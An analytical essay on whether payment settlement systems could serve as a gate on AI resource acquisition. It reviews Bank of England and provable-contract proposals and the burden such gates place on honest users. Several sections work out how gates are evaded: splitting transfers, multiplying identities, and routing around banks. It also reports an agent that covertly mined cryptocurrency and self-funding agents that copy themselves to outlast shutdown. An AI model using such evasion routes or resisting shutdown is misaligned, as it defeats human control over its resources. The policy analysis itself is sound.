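# Payment settlement systems as a limit on how fast AI can acquire resources

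## How large payments settle and where they can be stopped

Banks use payment settlement systems to pay one another. When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the first bank owes the second that amount, and settlement is the step at which it pays. Two systems settle most large dollar payments. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs Fedwire, and The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks, runs CHIPS (the Clearing House Interbank Payments System). Instructions for large cross-border payments mostly travel over SWIFT, a bank-owned network based in Belgium that carries messages but doesn't move money.

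Fedwire alone carried more than 54 million transfers worth more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, gave the daily average as 886,695 transfers of more than $5 million each. (That is a mean, and a small number of huge transfers between banks pulls it up.)

Some people want to use payment systems to govern AI because so much money passes through so few places. A post on a Bank of England blog is one example. They would add a gate, a check that a transfer must pass before it settles, to limit how fast an AI system, or the people running it, can acquire money and what money buys. Whether that could work depends a good deal on who handles a payment, what they know about it, and when it becomes too late to stop.

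### Why an AI system would want money

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to acquire resources, an idea Bostrom called instrumental convergence. More computing power, labour and equipment would help with nearly any long-term goal, such as curing a disease, proving theorems or making copies of itself, and money buys all three. A system that plans well therefore has a reason to gather money even if nobody made that one of its goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved a version of this for a class of simplified decision problems, showing that for most possible goals, the best strategy steers towards positions that keep more options open.

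The theorem is about perfect strategies, which a trained system may not have. A system with a small, bounded task has little use for $5 million. Gathering resources also makes sense only while the gains outweigh the expense and the risk of getting caught. A payment gate would add to that expense or risk, but it would not protect resources that a system can take without paying, such as computing power in a data centre it has broken into.

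Whether a bank can stop an AI's payment also depends on whether the operator, the person or organisation that runs the AI, wants it stopped. Most fraud checks at banks test whether the customer really gave the order. They have a fair chance of catching an AI that acts against its operator by using payment credentials it was never meant to have, because the operator would object if the bank called. If the operator is instead using the AI to get rich, the operator would confirm the payment, and these checks are close to useless. Stopping the payment would then require a rule about what people may buy, or how much, which somebody would have to write and defend.

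### One payment of $5 million

Suppose a Polish company buys $5 million of servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan and pays in dollars. The money goes through New York because most foreign banks keep their dollars there, even though neither company is American and the servers never enter the United States.

The payment begins when someone in the company's finance department enters an order in the bank's online portal, and usually a colleague approves it. These employees know who is paying, what for, and whether the servers exist, and they can stop the payment at no cost by not submitting or approving it. If the company has given the job to an AI agent with valid credentials, the bank receives the same instruction it would have received from a person.

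The sending bank in Warsaw confirms the login, checks that the account holds enough money and screens the names against sanctions lists. Software compares the payment with the customer's past behaviour, and if it looks odd, an employee may call the company or ask for an invoice. The bank knows the payer better than any other bank in the chain because it has the registration papers, the owners' names as the company declared them, and perhaps years of account history. It mostly has to rely on the company's word about what the payment is for, since an invoice can be made up. But it can refuse the order, or delay it while it asks questions, without anyone else's agreement.

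Then the Warsaw bank sends a message over SWIFT, which connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. The message names the payer, the payee and their banks, and gives the amount and sometimes the purpose. It is only an order, and no money has moved when it arrives. SWIFT can verify which bank's system sent a message, but not that anyone at the bank wanted it sent. Thieves used that gap in 2016 to send orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank. SWIFT has no relationship with the companies named in the messages, and its strongest measure is to disconnect a whole bank.

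The message goes to Bank A, a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for other banks and passes their payments on. The Warsaw bank keeps a dollar account there, and Bank A takes the $5 million out of it. Bank A's customer is the Warsaw bank, and it has never dealt with the Polish company directly. Its staff have a name, an address and a sum, but they probably know nothing about the company's owners. If a name matches an American sanctions list, the law requires Bank A to freeze or reject the payment. If something merely looks wrong, Bank A can hold the payment and send a question back through the chain of banks, which may take days to answer. Foreign banks take these questions seriously because a bank that loses its New York correspondents loses most of its ability to make dollar payments.

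How much Bank A can see has depended on message formats. Banks sometimes send the order straight to the payee's bank and move the dollars separately, with a "cover" message to the correspondents. Until 2009 the standard cover message had no fields for the payer's and payee's names, so a New York bank could settle a payment without knowing who was paying whom. SWIFT then introduced a format that includes both names.

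The Taiwanese supplier's bank keeps its own dollars at another New York bank, Bank B, so Bank A now has to pay Bank B. On Fedwire, Bank A instructs its Reserve Bank (one of the twelve regional banks of the Federal Reserve) to debit Bank A's account and credit Bank B's. According to the Federal Reserve, the transfer is "immediate, final, and irrevocable" once processed. Software checks whether the message is well formed and whether Bank A has the funds or the credit, then makes the transfer, and nobody at the Reserve Bank considers what the servers are for.

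The Fed might have the data to check payments itself. Since July 2025, Fedwire messages have followed ISO 20022, an international format that can carry more detail about each payment, and a press release on Business Wire said this would help with fraud and risk checks. But the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2026), a briefing on access to the central bank's accounts, notes that running these services gives the Fed no regulatory jurisdiction over the firms that use them. For now, the checking is left to the banks, and it has sometimes been minimal. Some banks load their wires as files through FedLine Advantage, one of the Fed's connection services, and until 16 November 2026 they could set verification of those messages to "None". Federal Reserve Financial Services' *On the Wire* told them that the default would become verifying every value message individually, though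 a new feature also lets them verify up to 200 at once.

If both foreign banks had used Bank A as their correspondent, Bank A would have settled the payment by adjusting their balances on its own books. Such payments never reach Fedwire or CHIPS, so a control placed there can't stop them.

Finally, Bank B credits the Taiwanese bank, which credits the supplier. The Taiwanese bank knows the supplier about as well as the Warsaw bank knows the payer. It can hold the money before crediting the supplier, and it can freeze whatever is still in the account if a court orders it to.

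A gate could be placed at the banks on either end of a payment, which know something about its purpose and ownership, but there are thousands of these banks and a determined customer can look for a lax one. A gate at the few institutions in the middle would be hard to avoid, but they know very little about the payments they process.

### Gross, net and final

Fedwire is a gross settlement system, in which each payment settles individually and in full. In a net system, banks add up what they owe each other and pay only the difference. If Bank A owes Bank B $100 million over a day and Bank B owes Bank A $97 million, gross settlement moves $197 million and net settlement moves $3 million.

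CHIPS combines features of gross and net settlement. Its participants deposit money at the start of the day, and an algorithm then matches payments that offset one another and releases them singly or in batches. Each payment is final on release. The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* show 42 participants and an average of $2.2 trillion a day in 2026 up to April.

A system that settles only net positions is a poor place to stop individual payments, because its files show what each bank owes but not who paid whom or for what. The Fed's National Settlement Service, for example, settles the closing positions of clearing arrangements using files of debits and credits that sum to zero. In the second quarter of 2026 it handled about 35 files a day worth some $132 billion, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *National Settlement Service (NSS)* (2026). Any check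 on individual payments has to happen before they are netted.

Gross settlement keeps payments separate, so banks need a lot of cash on hand. *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of Canada, explains that banks borrow from the central bank against collateral, which is costly, so their cash managers often delay outgoing payments until incoming ones arrive to fund them. Bank B may have been counting on that $5 million to make a payment of its own. If too many banks are short at once, the delays cascade, and in extreme cases payments stop across the system. In the paper's simple simulations, ChatGPT's o3 model, acting as cash manager, also held back small, non-urgent payments.

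Finality is the point after which nobody can reverse a settled payment without the recipient's consent or a court order. Fedwire payments become final as soon as they settle, so any later recall is only a request.

The timing of a check matters because money is harder to recover after settlement. Let V be the value of a bad payment and p the chance that a check spots it. A check before settlement saves pV on average, minus the cost of delaying honest payments. A check after settlement saves only prV, where r is the share of the money that can still be recovered. This share can fall quickly because the recipient can send the money on as soon as it arrives. A late check doesn't delay honest payments, and its p may well be higher because victims have complained and patterns have emerged by then. But if only a tenth of the money is left, p must be ten times higher to save as much, which is impossible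 if the early check would have caught more than one bad payment in ten.

### Other ways to move the same money

A payment rail is any system that carries payments from one party to another, and large-value systems are one kind. Two American rails now make instant payments between banks: RTP, which The Clearing House runs, and FedNow, which the Fed launched in 2023. The table compares them with Fedwire and CHIPS, using The Clearing House's *RTP Network Volume and Value Statistics* and Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow* (2026). Fedwire's daily value is the quarterly total divided by the number of business days.

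| Rail | Period in 2026 | Payments a day | Value a day | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedwire | January to March | 886,695 | about $4.6 trillion | over $5 million |
| CHIPS | January to April | 660,215 | $2.2 trillion | $3.35 million |
| RTP | January to September | 1,546,356 | $6.1 billion | $3,977 |
| FedNow | April to June | 54,921 | $3.0 billion | $54,957 |

For the economy as a whole, Fedwire is a chokepoint that nearly everything has to pass through. The two instant systems together move about 0.2% of what it moves, and Mueller notes that the private alternatives lack the capacity to take over all its transactions if it goes down. But a single operator doesn't need that much capacity. FedNow, RTP and same-day ACH (a batch system for bank transfers) all now accept payments of up to $10 million, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Turn $5.3 Million Wires Into Strategic Assets*,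 so the dollar leg of the server purchase could in principle go over one of them if the banks involved offered it.

FedNow has recently become easier to use for foreign payments. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised a rule that lets American banks use intermediaries to send money through FedNow. Correspondent banks can handle the foreign part of a transfer while FedNow processes the American part (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Finalizes Rule Allowing Intermediaries in FedNow Cross-Border Payments*, 2026).

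Instant systems such as FedNow also never close, and FedNow payments are as final as Fedwire's, according to the Richmond Fed. Fedwire's business day runs Monday to Friday, starting at 9 p.m. Eastern time the evening before and ending at 7 p.m., with a 6:45 p.m. cutoff for payments on behalf of customers. It is shut for 50 hours from Friday evening to Sunday evening, a delay in which someone might notice a mistake. The Fed plans to add Sundays and weekday holidays no earlier than 2028, according to OBA's *Fed announces expanded operating days of payment services* (2025), a notice from a bankers' association. That would cut the weekend gap to about a day.

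With cards, by contrast, the issuer approves a purchase in seconds and the banks settle later, usually in net totals. The cardholder can often dispute the charge for months afterwards, and the merchant's bank may then have to return the money. Checking a card payment after it is made can therefore still be useful, but cards are rarely used for purchases as large as $5 million of servers.

On a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, payers can send any sum at any hour without going through a bank that could refuse the payment. Once the network has added enough later entries to the ledger, a transfer is practically impossible to reverse. Any control lies with the exchanges where people swap tokens for ordinary money and with the issuers of stablecoins (tokens meant to hold the value of a currency), who can usually freeze the tokens they issue.

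### Who may hold an account at the Federal Reserve

An AI system or its operator normally needs a bank to send a Fedwire payment, because only institutions with a master account at a Reserve Bank can take part. *Federal Reserve Requests Comments on Proposal Detailing Payment Account*, a note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the institutions that may apply for an account: banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, institutions with federal deposit insurance, and institutions eligible to apply for that insurance. The account requirement therefore already screens institutions, but it lets their payments through.

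Eligibility doesn't guarantee an account. Under guidelines from 2022, Reserve Banks sort eligible applicants into three tiers, from least to most scrutiny: insured banks, uninsured institutions under federal supervision, and chartered institutions with neither insurance nor federal supervision. The Congressional Research Service found that only three applicants from the last tier received an account between December 2022 and May 2026. At the end of May 2026, 357 institutions without federal deposit insurance had accounts. They made up about 4% of all account holders and were mostly foreign banks and state credit unions.

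Custodia, a Wyoming bank that focuses on cryptocurrency, sued over its application for a master account and lost. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit* (2026). The decision left in place an appeals court ruling that Reserve Banks may turn away legally eligible applicants.

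In May 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed a limited "payment account" for eligible institutions that only want to clear and settle payments. Holders would earn no interest and get no credit from the Fed. They could use only services that automatically reject overdrafts, but they would still have access to Fedwire. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the proposal because he thought its safeguards against money laundering were too weak. The Fed would add no new money-laundering rules for holders, though it could ask them from time to time to show that they comply with the existing ones. If more firms settle their own payments, fewer payments will pass through a second institution that might question them.

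### Four kinds of gate

A gate can do four things to a transfer: block it, delay it, cap it, or demand proof.

A block refuses the payment outright, usually because a name is on a list. It causes little delay or expense for everyone else as long as the list is accurate and the names are real. Someone has to know whom to list, which is hard if the target is an AI system behind an unknown company.

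A delay holds the payment for a set time or until somebody has reviewed it. It doesn't require knowing in advance who is dangerous, and it gives an operator time to notice that an AI has emptied the account. But if a gate on Fedwire held just 1% of transfers for review, reviewers would face nearly 8,900 a day. At half an hour each, that is full-time work for about 550 people, and if the held transfers were of average size, each day's would total about $46 billion. Much of the traffic is routine. Federal Reserve Financial Services lists federal tax payments and short-term lending between banks among the uses of Fedwire, and both are time-sensitive.

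The $10 million ceiling on instant payments applies to each payment, so it mostly changes how many payments people make. The Fed's proposed payment account would cap the balance left at the end of the day, with a hard ceiling of $1 billion, as American Banker's *Fed advances 'skinny' payment accounts for nonbanks* reports. A holder could still move far more than that through the account during the day. To slow someone's gathering of resources, a cap would have to apply to everything the person pays or receives over some period, across all their accounts and banks. No one in the payment chain above can see all of those payments.

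A gate that demands proof releases money only when the payer shows that some condition holds. Today the proof is a document, such as an invoice or a passport, and a person judges it. Some proposals go further and call for provable contracts, which are rules built into hardware or software that permit an action only when given a machine-checked proof. A machine can check that a licence carries a valid signature, or that a payment stays within a budget the operator signed. Such checks would help against an AI that exceeds its authority, unless it has also obtained the signing key. But nobody can prove at the time of payment that the servers being bought will be used for the purpose the buyer gave the bank.

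## Proposals to govern AI through access to payments

Peter Denton argued in September 2025 that governments could control AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own to reach a goal) by controlling their access to money. He made this argument in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, the Bank of England blog post mentioned earlier. Denton works in the Bank's payments operations division, but the blog publishes the personal views of staff, and his proposal isn't Bank policy.

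He begins with the chips that companies use to train large AI models. Regulators like to control computing power because they can measure it, detect it and deny it to people, and because only a few firms supply it. But controls on training do little about a model that is already in use. Denton thinks finance could take over at that point because it has the same four properties:

- It is quantifiable. Every payment has an amount, so a regulator can write a limit in dollars.
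- It is concentrated. A few banks, card networks and messaging systems handle most of the traffic.
- It is detectable, because those firms keep records.
- It is excludable, because they can refuse a payment or a customer.

All four are true of payments in general, but governing AI through payments requires them to be true of payments made by AI. Detection is the weak point, because an agent with valid credentials sends the same payment order a person would.

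Denton expects money to matter a lot to AI agents. He borrows the word "unhobbling" from the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who uses it for changes that make a trained model more capable without much extra computing power, such as better prompts or access to a web browser. A bank account is a tool like the browser, and an agent can use it to buy labour, computing power, and advertising that changes what people think of AI. Denton calls his approach "reversible unhobbling" because a regulator can take back an account, unlike a model that someone has already released. He says governments could relax the rules if the fears turn out to be overblown.

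He lists five possible rules:

1. Owners must register any wallet that an agent controls.
2. Payment firms manage more tightly the software interfaces (APIs) through which agents reach them.
3. Agents' wallets have limits on what they may buy, or on the number or value of their payments.
4. Payment firms flag unusual activity by agents and pass it to someone for review.
5. Authorities arrange powers in advance to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

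People would control their finances as they do now, and only agents would face the extra rules. Denton calls this a two-tiered financial system.

If agents come to rely on firms such as Visa, SWIFT and Stripe, he argues, cutting off their access would work as a "kill switch". AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy. This seems right for an agent that runs an online shop but wrong for one whose operator pays the bills, because that agent never needed a wallet. It also fails for an agent that takes resources without paying. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, mention an agent under development at Alibaba that opened hidden network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, getting both computing power and money.

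More senior people at the Bank have also discussed kill switches, but for trading. Seers (2026), reporting on deputy governor Sarah Breeden's speech *Agents of change* (2026), wrote that the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such a switch would temporarily stop everyone's trades but leave an AI agent free to pay its suppliers. Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. If she is right, software will have to do most of the checking at any payment gate.

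### Chokepoint theory

Denton takes his argument about concentration from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). In *Weaponised interdependence*, they set out to explain why global networks have given so much power to a few governments, when many scholars expected them to spread it.

In their explanation, a bank that wants to send payment messages joins the network most other banks already use, because that network is the most useful to it, and this makes the network more attractive to the next bank. SWIFT grew this way. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they worried about depending on a rival system owned by the bank that became Citibank. In 1977 it still connected only about 500 firms in 22 countries. A bank that dislikes SWIFT can't easily leave, because the banks it deals with would have to leave too.

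A hub like this has offices and computers in some country, so that country's government has legal power over it. Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use that power. It can read the information passing through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Besides having the hub on its territory, a government needs laws and agencies that can make the hub obey. Farrell and Newman illustrate this by comparing finance with the internet. In finance, the US Treasury could issue subpoenas and threaten sanctions, so the United States, with European help, could both watch and block. Most of the big internet companies are American too, and US agencies collected huge amounts of data from them. But the government mostly didn't block other countries' access, because it had few legal tools to make the companies shut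 them out and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests.

Payments already pass through central hubs where AI's access could be restricted, but the institutions needed to restrict it do not exist yet. It is easy to put an Iranian bank on a sanctions list because the bank has a name and a SWIFT code, but an AI agent has neither unless somebody assigns it an identity.

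Denton draws on work by Chan, Wei and colleagues, whose *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests two ways to identify agents. "Identity binding" would verify who a person or company is and link that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. An "agent ID" would hold information about one running copy of an agent, such as any safety certificates it has. Chan and colleagues point out that such IDs are useful only if others recognise them. An agent that works through its owner's bank login also doesn't have to show one.

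Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, thinks a government needs something close to a monopoly over a network to use it as leverage. China can put real pressure on buyers of rare earths because it refines about 90% of the world's supply. The United States takes only about 13% of the world's imports, so a country shut out of the American market can still sell to most of the world. Farrell and Newman give oil as an example of a market with so many buyers and sellers that it has no single point of control. How much a gate constrains an AI operator with a few million dollars to move depends on the share of usable routes it covers.

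### The answer on cryptocurrency

An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay without a bank. Denton has three replies. First, most hiring and purchasing still involves the regulated financial system. Second, an agent that uses cryptocurrency still needs "ramps", such as exchanges, to change it into ordinary money and back, and regulators can watch those. Third, even decentralised networks tend to develop hubs, such as large exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

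Marino and Juels agree that the ramps are a control point but have much less confidence in them. Blockchain's designers meant to avoid the kind of control banks have over ordinary money. Some exchanges and stablecoins enforce identity checks poorly, and as more sellers accept stablecoins directly, fewer users will need a ramp. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but money launderers still favor them. Wallet addresses don't carry names, so it may be hard to tell whether a person or an AI agent made a payment.

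Denton's third reply omits half of the theory it relies on, which is that a hub gives a government power only if the government has legal authority over the hub and an agency to apply that authority. A large exchange could develop in a country whose government has neither, or welcomes the business.

Agents currently pay each other only small sums this way. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that x402, a standard for paying websites in stablecoins, carried more than 150 million payments in its first nine months, totaling about $50 million. The average payment was about 33 cents, far below what a gate on large transfers would catch. These sums are also too small to refute Denton's first reply.

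### Provable contracts

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, whose argument about resource acquisition came up earlier, propose controls that don't depend on anyone's judgement. Their proposal relies on the fact that even a very capable AI can't prove a false theorem, though it might fool, bribe or blackmail the people who guard a dangerous machine.

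Proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check. A checker for Metamath, one formal system, takes about 300 lines of code. So people could have an AI they don't trust find proofs, and check them with a small program they do trust.

To set up a provable contract, people would write down, in a formal language, the condition under which a machine may act. They would then put the condition and a proof checker into secure hardware that controls the machine. An AI would submit each request to the machine with a proof that the request meets the condition, and the machine would act only if the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of such machines include DNA synthesisers, drones and the chips that run AI. They also propose "meta-contracts", which restrict how anyone can create or change other contracts, for example by requiring a particular voting procedure.

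They don't propose a gate on bank payments, though they call provable contracts a generalisation of smart contracts, the programs on a blockchain that move tokens when certain conditions hold. Their closest idea to a payment gate is an AI chip that runs only while it receives a steady "drip" of crypto-tokens. A regulator could issue tokens that expire quickly, then stop the supply to shut down every system that depended on them. These tokens are permits that limit how much an AI can run, regardless of how much money it has.

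Omohundro's 2025 restatement, *Regulating AGI*, describes the contract as a gatekeeper between an AI and whatever it acts on. It mentions auctions, marketplace transactions and finance on blockchains, but again not settlement between banks. Applying provable contracts to Fedwire or SWIFT therefore extends the idea. The extension is fairly natural, since Omohundro says such contracts can enforce any constraint "that can be precisely stated".

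Central banks have tried something similar without AI in mind. *Project Mandala* (2024), an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), turned some countries' rules on sanctions and capital flows into code. A "rules engine" applies them to a proposed cross-border payment, and a "proof engine" produces a cryptographic proof that the payment complies. Banks can attach this proof to a SWIFT payment instruction or to digital central bank money, and the funds move only after the checks are complete. The experiment showed that the technology works, and the BIS is now measuring whether it brings real benefits. Banks are still responsible for interpreting and applying the rules, and the proof does not verify the facts they enter.

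*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents in finance. Many current safeguards use a second language model to judge whether an action looks acceptable, which gives only a probabilistic answer. The paper proposes requiring a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that the action follows the rules. It cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million to a software error. A limit on the firm's total orders would be easy to write in Lean, but most of the limits people would like to place on AI would not be easy to write this way.

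### A rule for one transfer

Suppose the Polish company in the earlier example has an AI agent that buys its servers. Its bank wants a rule for releasing the agent's payments. Let x be the amount of a payment, B the balance of the account, and S the total that the account has sent in the past 24 hours. With a daily cap of $6 million, the part of the rule that a machine could enforce might be:

The payment is released only if the signature is valid, x ≤ B, S + x ≤ $6 million, and the payee isn't on a sanctions list.

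A regulator worried about AI would want to add conditions about purpose, ownership and who made the decision. The table sorts all seven.

| Condition | Can a machine prove it? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The account's registered key signed the order | Yes | Who was holding the key |
| The account has enough money | Yes | Nothing, if the bank's ledger is right |
| The day's total stays under the cap | Yes, for one account | What the payer sends from other accounts |
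| The payee's name isn't on the sanctions list | Yes | Whether the name is the real one |
| The buyer will use the servers as stated | No | An invoice shows only what someone wrote on it |
| The registered owner really controls the company | No | The register holds what the owner declared |
| A person, and not an AI, decided to pay | No | A click doesn't show who did the thinking |

Even the easy conditions have to be implemented carefully. If the agent sends two payments of $4 million at the same moment, each is under the cap when the bank checks it, but together they exceed it. The software therefore has to reserve the first amount before it checks the second. A cap across several banks would need a shared running total, which requires the banks to agree on who the customer is.

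The hard conditions involve facts outside the payment system. A supplier could sign a statement about what the servers are for, and a machine could prove that the signature is genuine, but the statement's accuracy would still depend on whether the supplier is honest and well informed. The last condition is probably the hardest, because a manager may look at an AI's suggested payment for two seconds and approve it. It's then unclear whether the manager or the AI decided, and more cryptography won't settle that.

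Better AI doesn't help much here. AI systems are now very good at finding proofs, but someone still has to define "harmful use" in terms of data the checker can read. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that nobody can yet formally specify "don't harm humans", and suggest starting with things that are easy to specify. In payments, the signature, the balance and the cap are easy to specify.

### Splitting a payment

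Some gates flag suspicious payments instead of enforcing a fixed rule. An obvious way to evade them is to split a large payment into small ones, but whether this works depends on how the gate flags payments.

Suppose an operator wants to move $10 million, and the gate flags each transfer with probability 5%, independently of the others. Under these assumptions, splitting the money looks like a bad plan, because the chance that n transfers all pass is 0.95^n. That chance is 95% for one transfer of $10 million, about 60% for ten transfers of $1 million, and about 0.6% for a hundred transfers of $100,000.

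But the effect of splitting the money depends on what the bank does after a flag. If the bank stops only the flagged transfer, the operator loses 5% of the money on average, however it is split. A hundred small transfers would still get an average of $9.5 million through, with less risk of losing everything at once. If the first flag freezes the account, splitting reduces the amount that gets through. An operator who sends the transfers one after another gets an average of $7.6 million through with ten transfers and only $1.9 million with a hundred.

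The assumption of independence is also doing a lot of work. Screening software doesn't toss a coin for each payment. It looks at features such as the amount, the payee and the customer's history, and if it passes one ordinary-looking payment it will probably pass the next one like it. Suppose there is an even chance that the operator's payments look ordinary and the gate never flags them. Otherwise they look odd, and the gate flags each with probability 10%. The average is still 5%, but the chance that all hundred pass is now

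0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9^100 ≈ 50%,

compared with 0.6% before. Uncertainty of this kind always helps the sender. For any given average flag rate, the chance of getting everything through is lowest when the rate is the same for every sender.

A bank may find a hundred transfers to one supplier in a day more suspicious than any one of them alone, but only if it knows that they come from the same sender. If the operator sends them from a hundred accounts that nobody has linked, each flag freezes only one account, and about 95 transfers arrive.

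The same problem affects caps. Suppose each identity may send $100,000 a day. An operator with one identity needs 100 days to move $10 million, while an operator with a hundred needs one day. Moving W dollars in T days under a daily cap of C takes W/(CT) identities, rounded up. If a usable identity costs $1,000, a hundred of them cost 1% of the money. At $50,000 each they cost half of it, which would put off most people. But an operator willing to wait 30 days would need only four, for $200,000, or 2%. A cap can therefore slow an operator down considerably when identities are expensive, but it doesn't stop anyone, and it has little effect when identities are cheap. Chan and colleagues discuss the general problem of Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many fake identities to undermine a network, and they see identity binding as a defence. The strength of that defence depends on how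 hard it is to get the underlying documents.

### The burden on honest users

By the earlier calculation, a gate that flags 1% of Fedwire transfers would hold about 8,900 payments a day for review, worth about $46 billion in total. The total would be higher if the gate mostly flagged large payments, and probably much lower if it exempted payments that banks make on their own behalf.

The 5% rate in the splitting example is much worse, because it would mean about 44,000 reviews a day and about $230 billion held. At half an hour per review, that is full-time work for about 2,800 people. The 0.6% figure, which made the gate look effective, therefore comes from a gate that probably nobody would run.

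Honest companies also make many payments. A company that sends 100 wires a year has a 63% chance of at least one hold if the gate flags 1% of transfers at random, and a 99.4% chance if it flags 5%. The same calculation applies to someone who splits a large transfer into many small ones, so a gate can treat the two differently only if it has information that distinguishes them.

Most reviews would find nothing. Suppose ten Fedwire transfers a day should be stopped and the gate flags all of them. At a 1% flag rate, reviewers would check nearly 890 payments for each bad one. Someone who clears payments for weeks without finding anything will tend to approve the next one too, so the chance of catching a bad payment at review may be much lower than the flag rate suggests. Limiting the gate to payments from registered agents would improve the ratio, because there are fewer of them and the check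 can be stricter, but this again depends on operators registering their agents.

### Power, privacy and exclusion

A switch that can cut an AI system off from money can also cut off a charity, a newspaper or a competitor. Denton leaves open who should control it. Central banks might have emergency powers when financial stability is at risk, while consumer regulators oversee the registration of wallets, or governments could create a new authority for AI agents. Munday notes in a later post on the same blog, *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, that the Bank of England already operates and oversees payment systems and coordinates their design, so giving it the switch as well would concentrate a great deal of power in one institution.

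SWIFT's history gives some reason to worry. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to its records. SWIFT refused, saying it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, and SWIFT secretly handed over data. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Nobody had designed the system for coercion, and the change took twenty years. Farrell and Newman use this history as an example of how networks built for efficiency become tools of coercion.

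One reply is to have governments share the power to cut off access to payments. In 2012 both the United States and the EU wanted Iranian banks cut off from SWIFT, and Farrell and Newman doubt that either could easily have done it alone. In 2018, however, American threats were enough to make SWIFT disconnect important Iranian institutions even though the EU objected. Sharing the power doesn't help much if one government can make the company act by threatening it.

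Legal limits might do better. A law could require a court to confirm any cut-off within a few days, and make the cut-off powers expire unless the legislature renews them. Provable meta-contracts could add a technical limit, such as requiring signatures from three of five agencies before a payment system disconnects an agent. A machine can check the signatures but not whether all five agencies take orders from the same president. If the rules were hard to change, any mistakes in them would also be hard to fix.

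A payment kill switch would also be a target. Anyone who broke into it, including an AI, could use it against other people's systems. Tegmark and Omohundro admit a similar weakness in hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it, because attackers could disable it by tampering with it deliberately.

Governments that use a chokepoint too often may lose it. Farrell and Newman expect countries that fear exclusion to build their own networks, and they think the greatest danger to American power would come from allies doing so. By 2025 the United States faced rivals that could use chokepoints of their own, according to *The Weaponized World Economy* in Foreign Affairs. If an American gate made it slow or risky to pay for AI services in dollars, foreign companies would have one more reason to pay some other way. However, networks are hard to leave, so a gate might work for years before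 companies switched.

The privacy objection applies most strongly to caps, because enforcing one would require somebody to know about all of a person's accounts. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold identity information and release it only to people with a legal right to it, or that an agent could reveal only that some real person is responsible for it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could let a payer prove that the day's total is under the cap while keeping each payment secret. But such a proof covers only the accounts included in it. To stop people from leaving one out, the system would have to tie every account to a single identity from opening, which many people would dislike more than the cap.

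Some people and companies can't easily pass the checks, such as refugees without papers, new companies without a payment history, and customers of small foreign banks. Reviewing them costs money, and a bank that earns little from them may prefer to close their accounts. Exempting small payments would spare most individuals, but it would also let through small payments by agents. Denton's two tiers would in principle protect everyone who isn't using an agent, but banks can't reliably tell who is. A bank that faces penalties for missing an agent will be tempted to ask all its customers for proof. A small business that lets an AI pay its invoices, or a blind customer who relies on one to use the bank's website, would end up in the restricted tier.

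## How AI systems obtain and spend money

A payment gate can only slow purchases made through the systems it covers. An AI system could earn money, receive it from a person or company, steal it, or take computing power without paying, and only some of these routes involve Fedwire. A company that puts $50 million into its AI business will probably wire the money, and thieves who trick a finance department often receive it by wire too. An agent doesn't need a wire to earn a few hundred dollars from a website, and it makes no payment at all if it breaks into a data centre to use the computers there.

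### Earning money

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, discuss AI agents that would pay their own way without a human sponsor. An agent can do this if its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

An agent's costs are running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and redoing failed work. An agent that earns enough to cover these costs no longer needs a sponsor's money, but the company that hosts it can still switch it off. To survive that, it would have to start new copies of itself faster than people shut them down.

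There isn't much evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their computing costs. In one case that Qu and colleagues cite, an agent wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At $2.50 an hour, $200 rents one high-end AI chip for 80 hours, which is less than half the week. An agent using a cheaper model might have broken even. MiniMax M2.5 reportedly costs about $1 an hour in some configurations, or $168 for a full week, which would leave $32 for other expenses.

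Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. Agents successfully completed only 2.5% of them. Both results are from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then, so agents can probably earn more now.

An agent called Terminal of Truths did far better, but its success would be hard to repeat. Someone gave it a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency named GOAT, and the agent's promotion raised the value of its holdings to over $1 million, according to Marino and Juels. That value is based on the market price, and the agent might not have been able to sell all its GOAT at that price.

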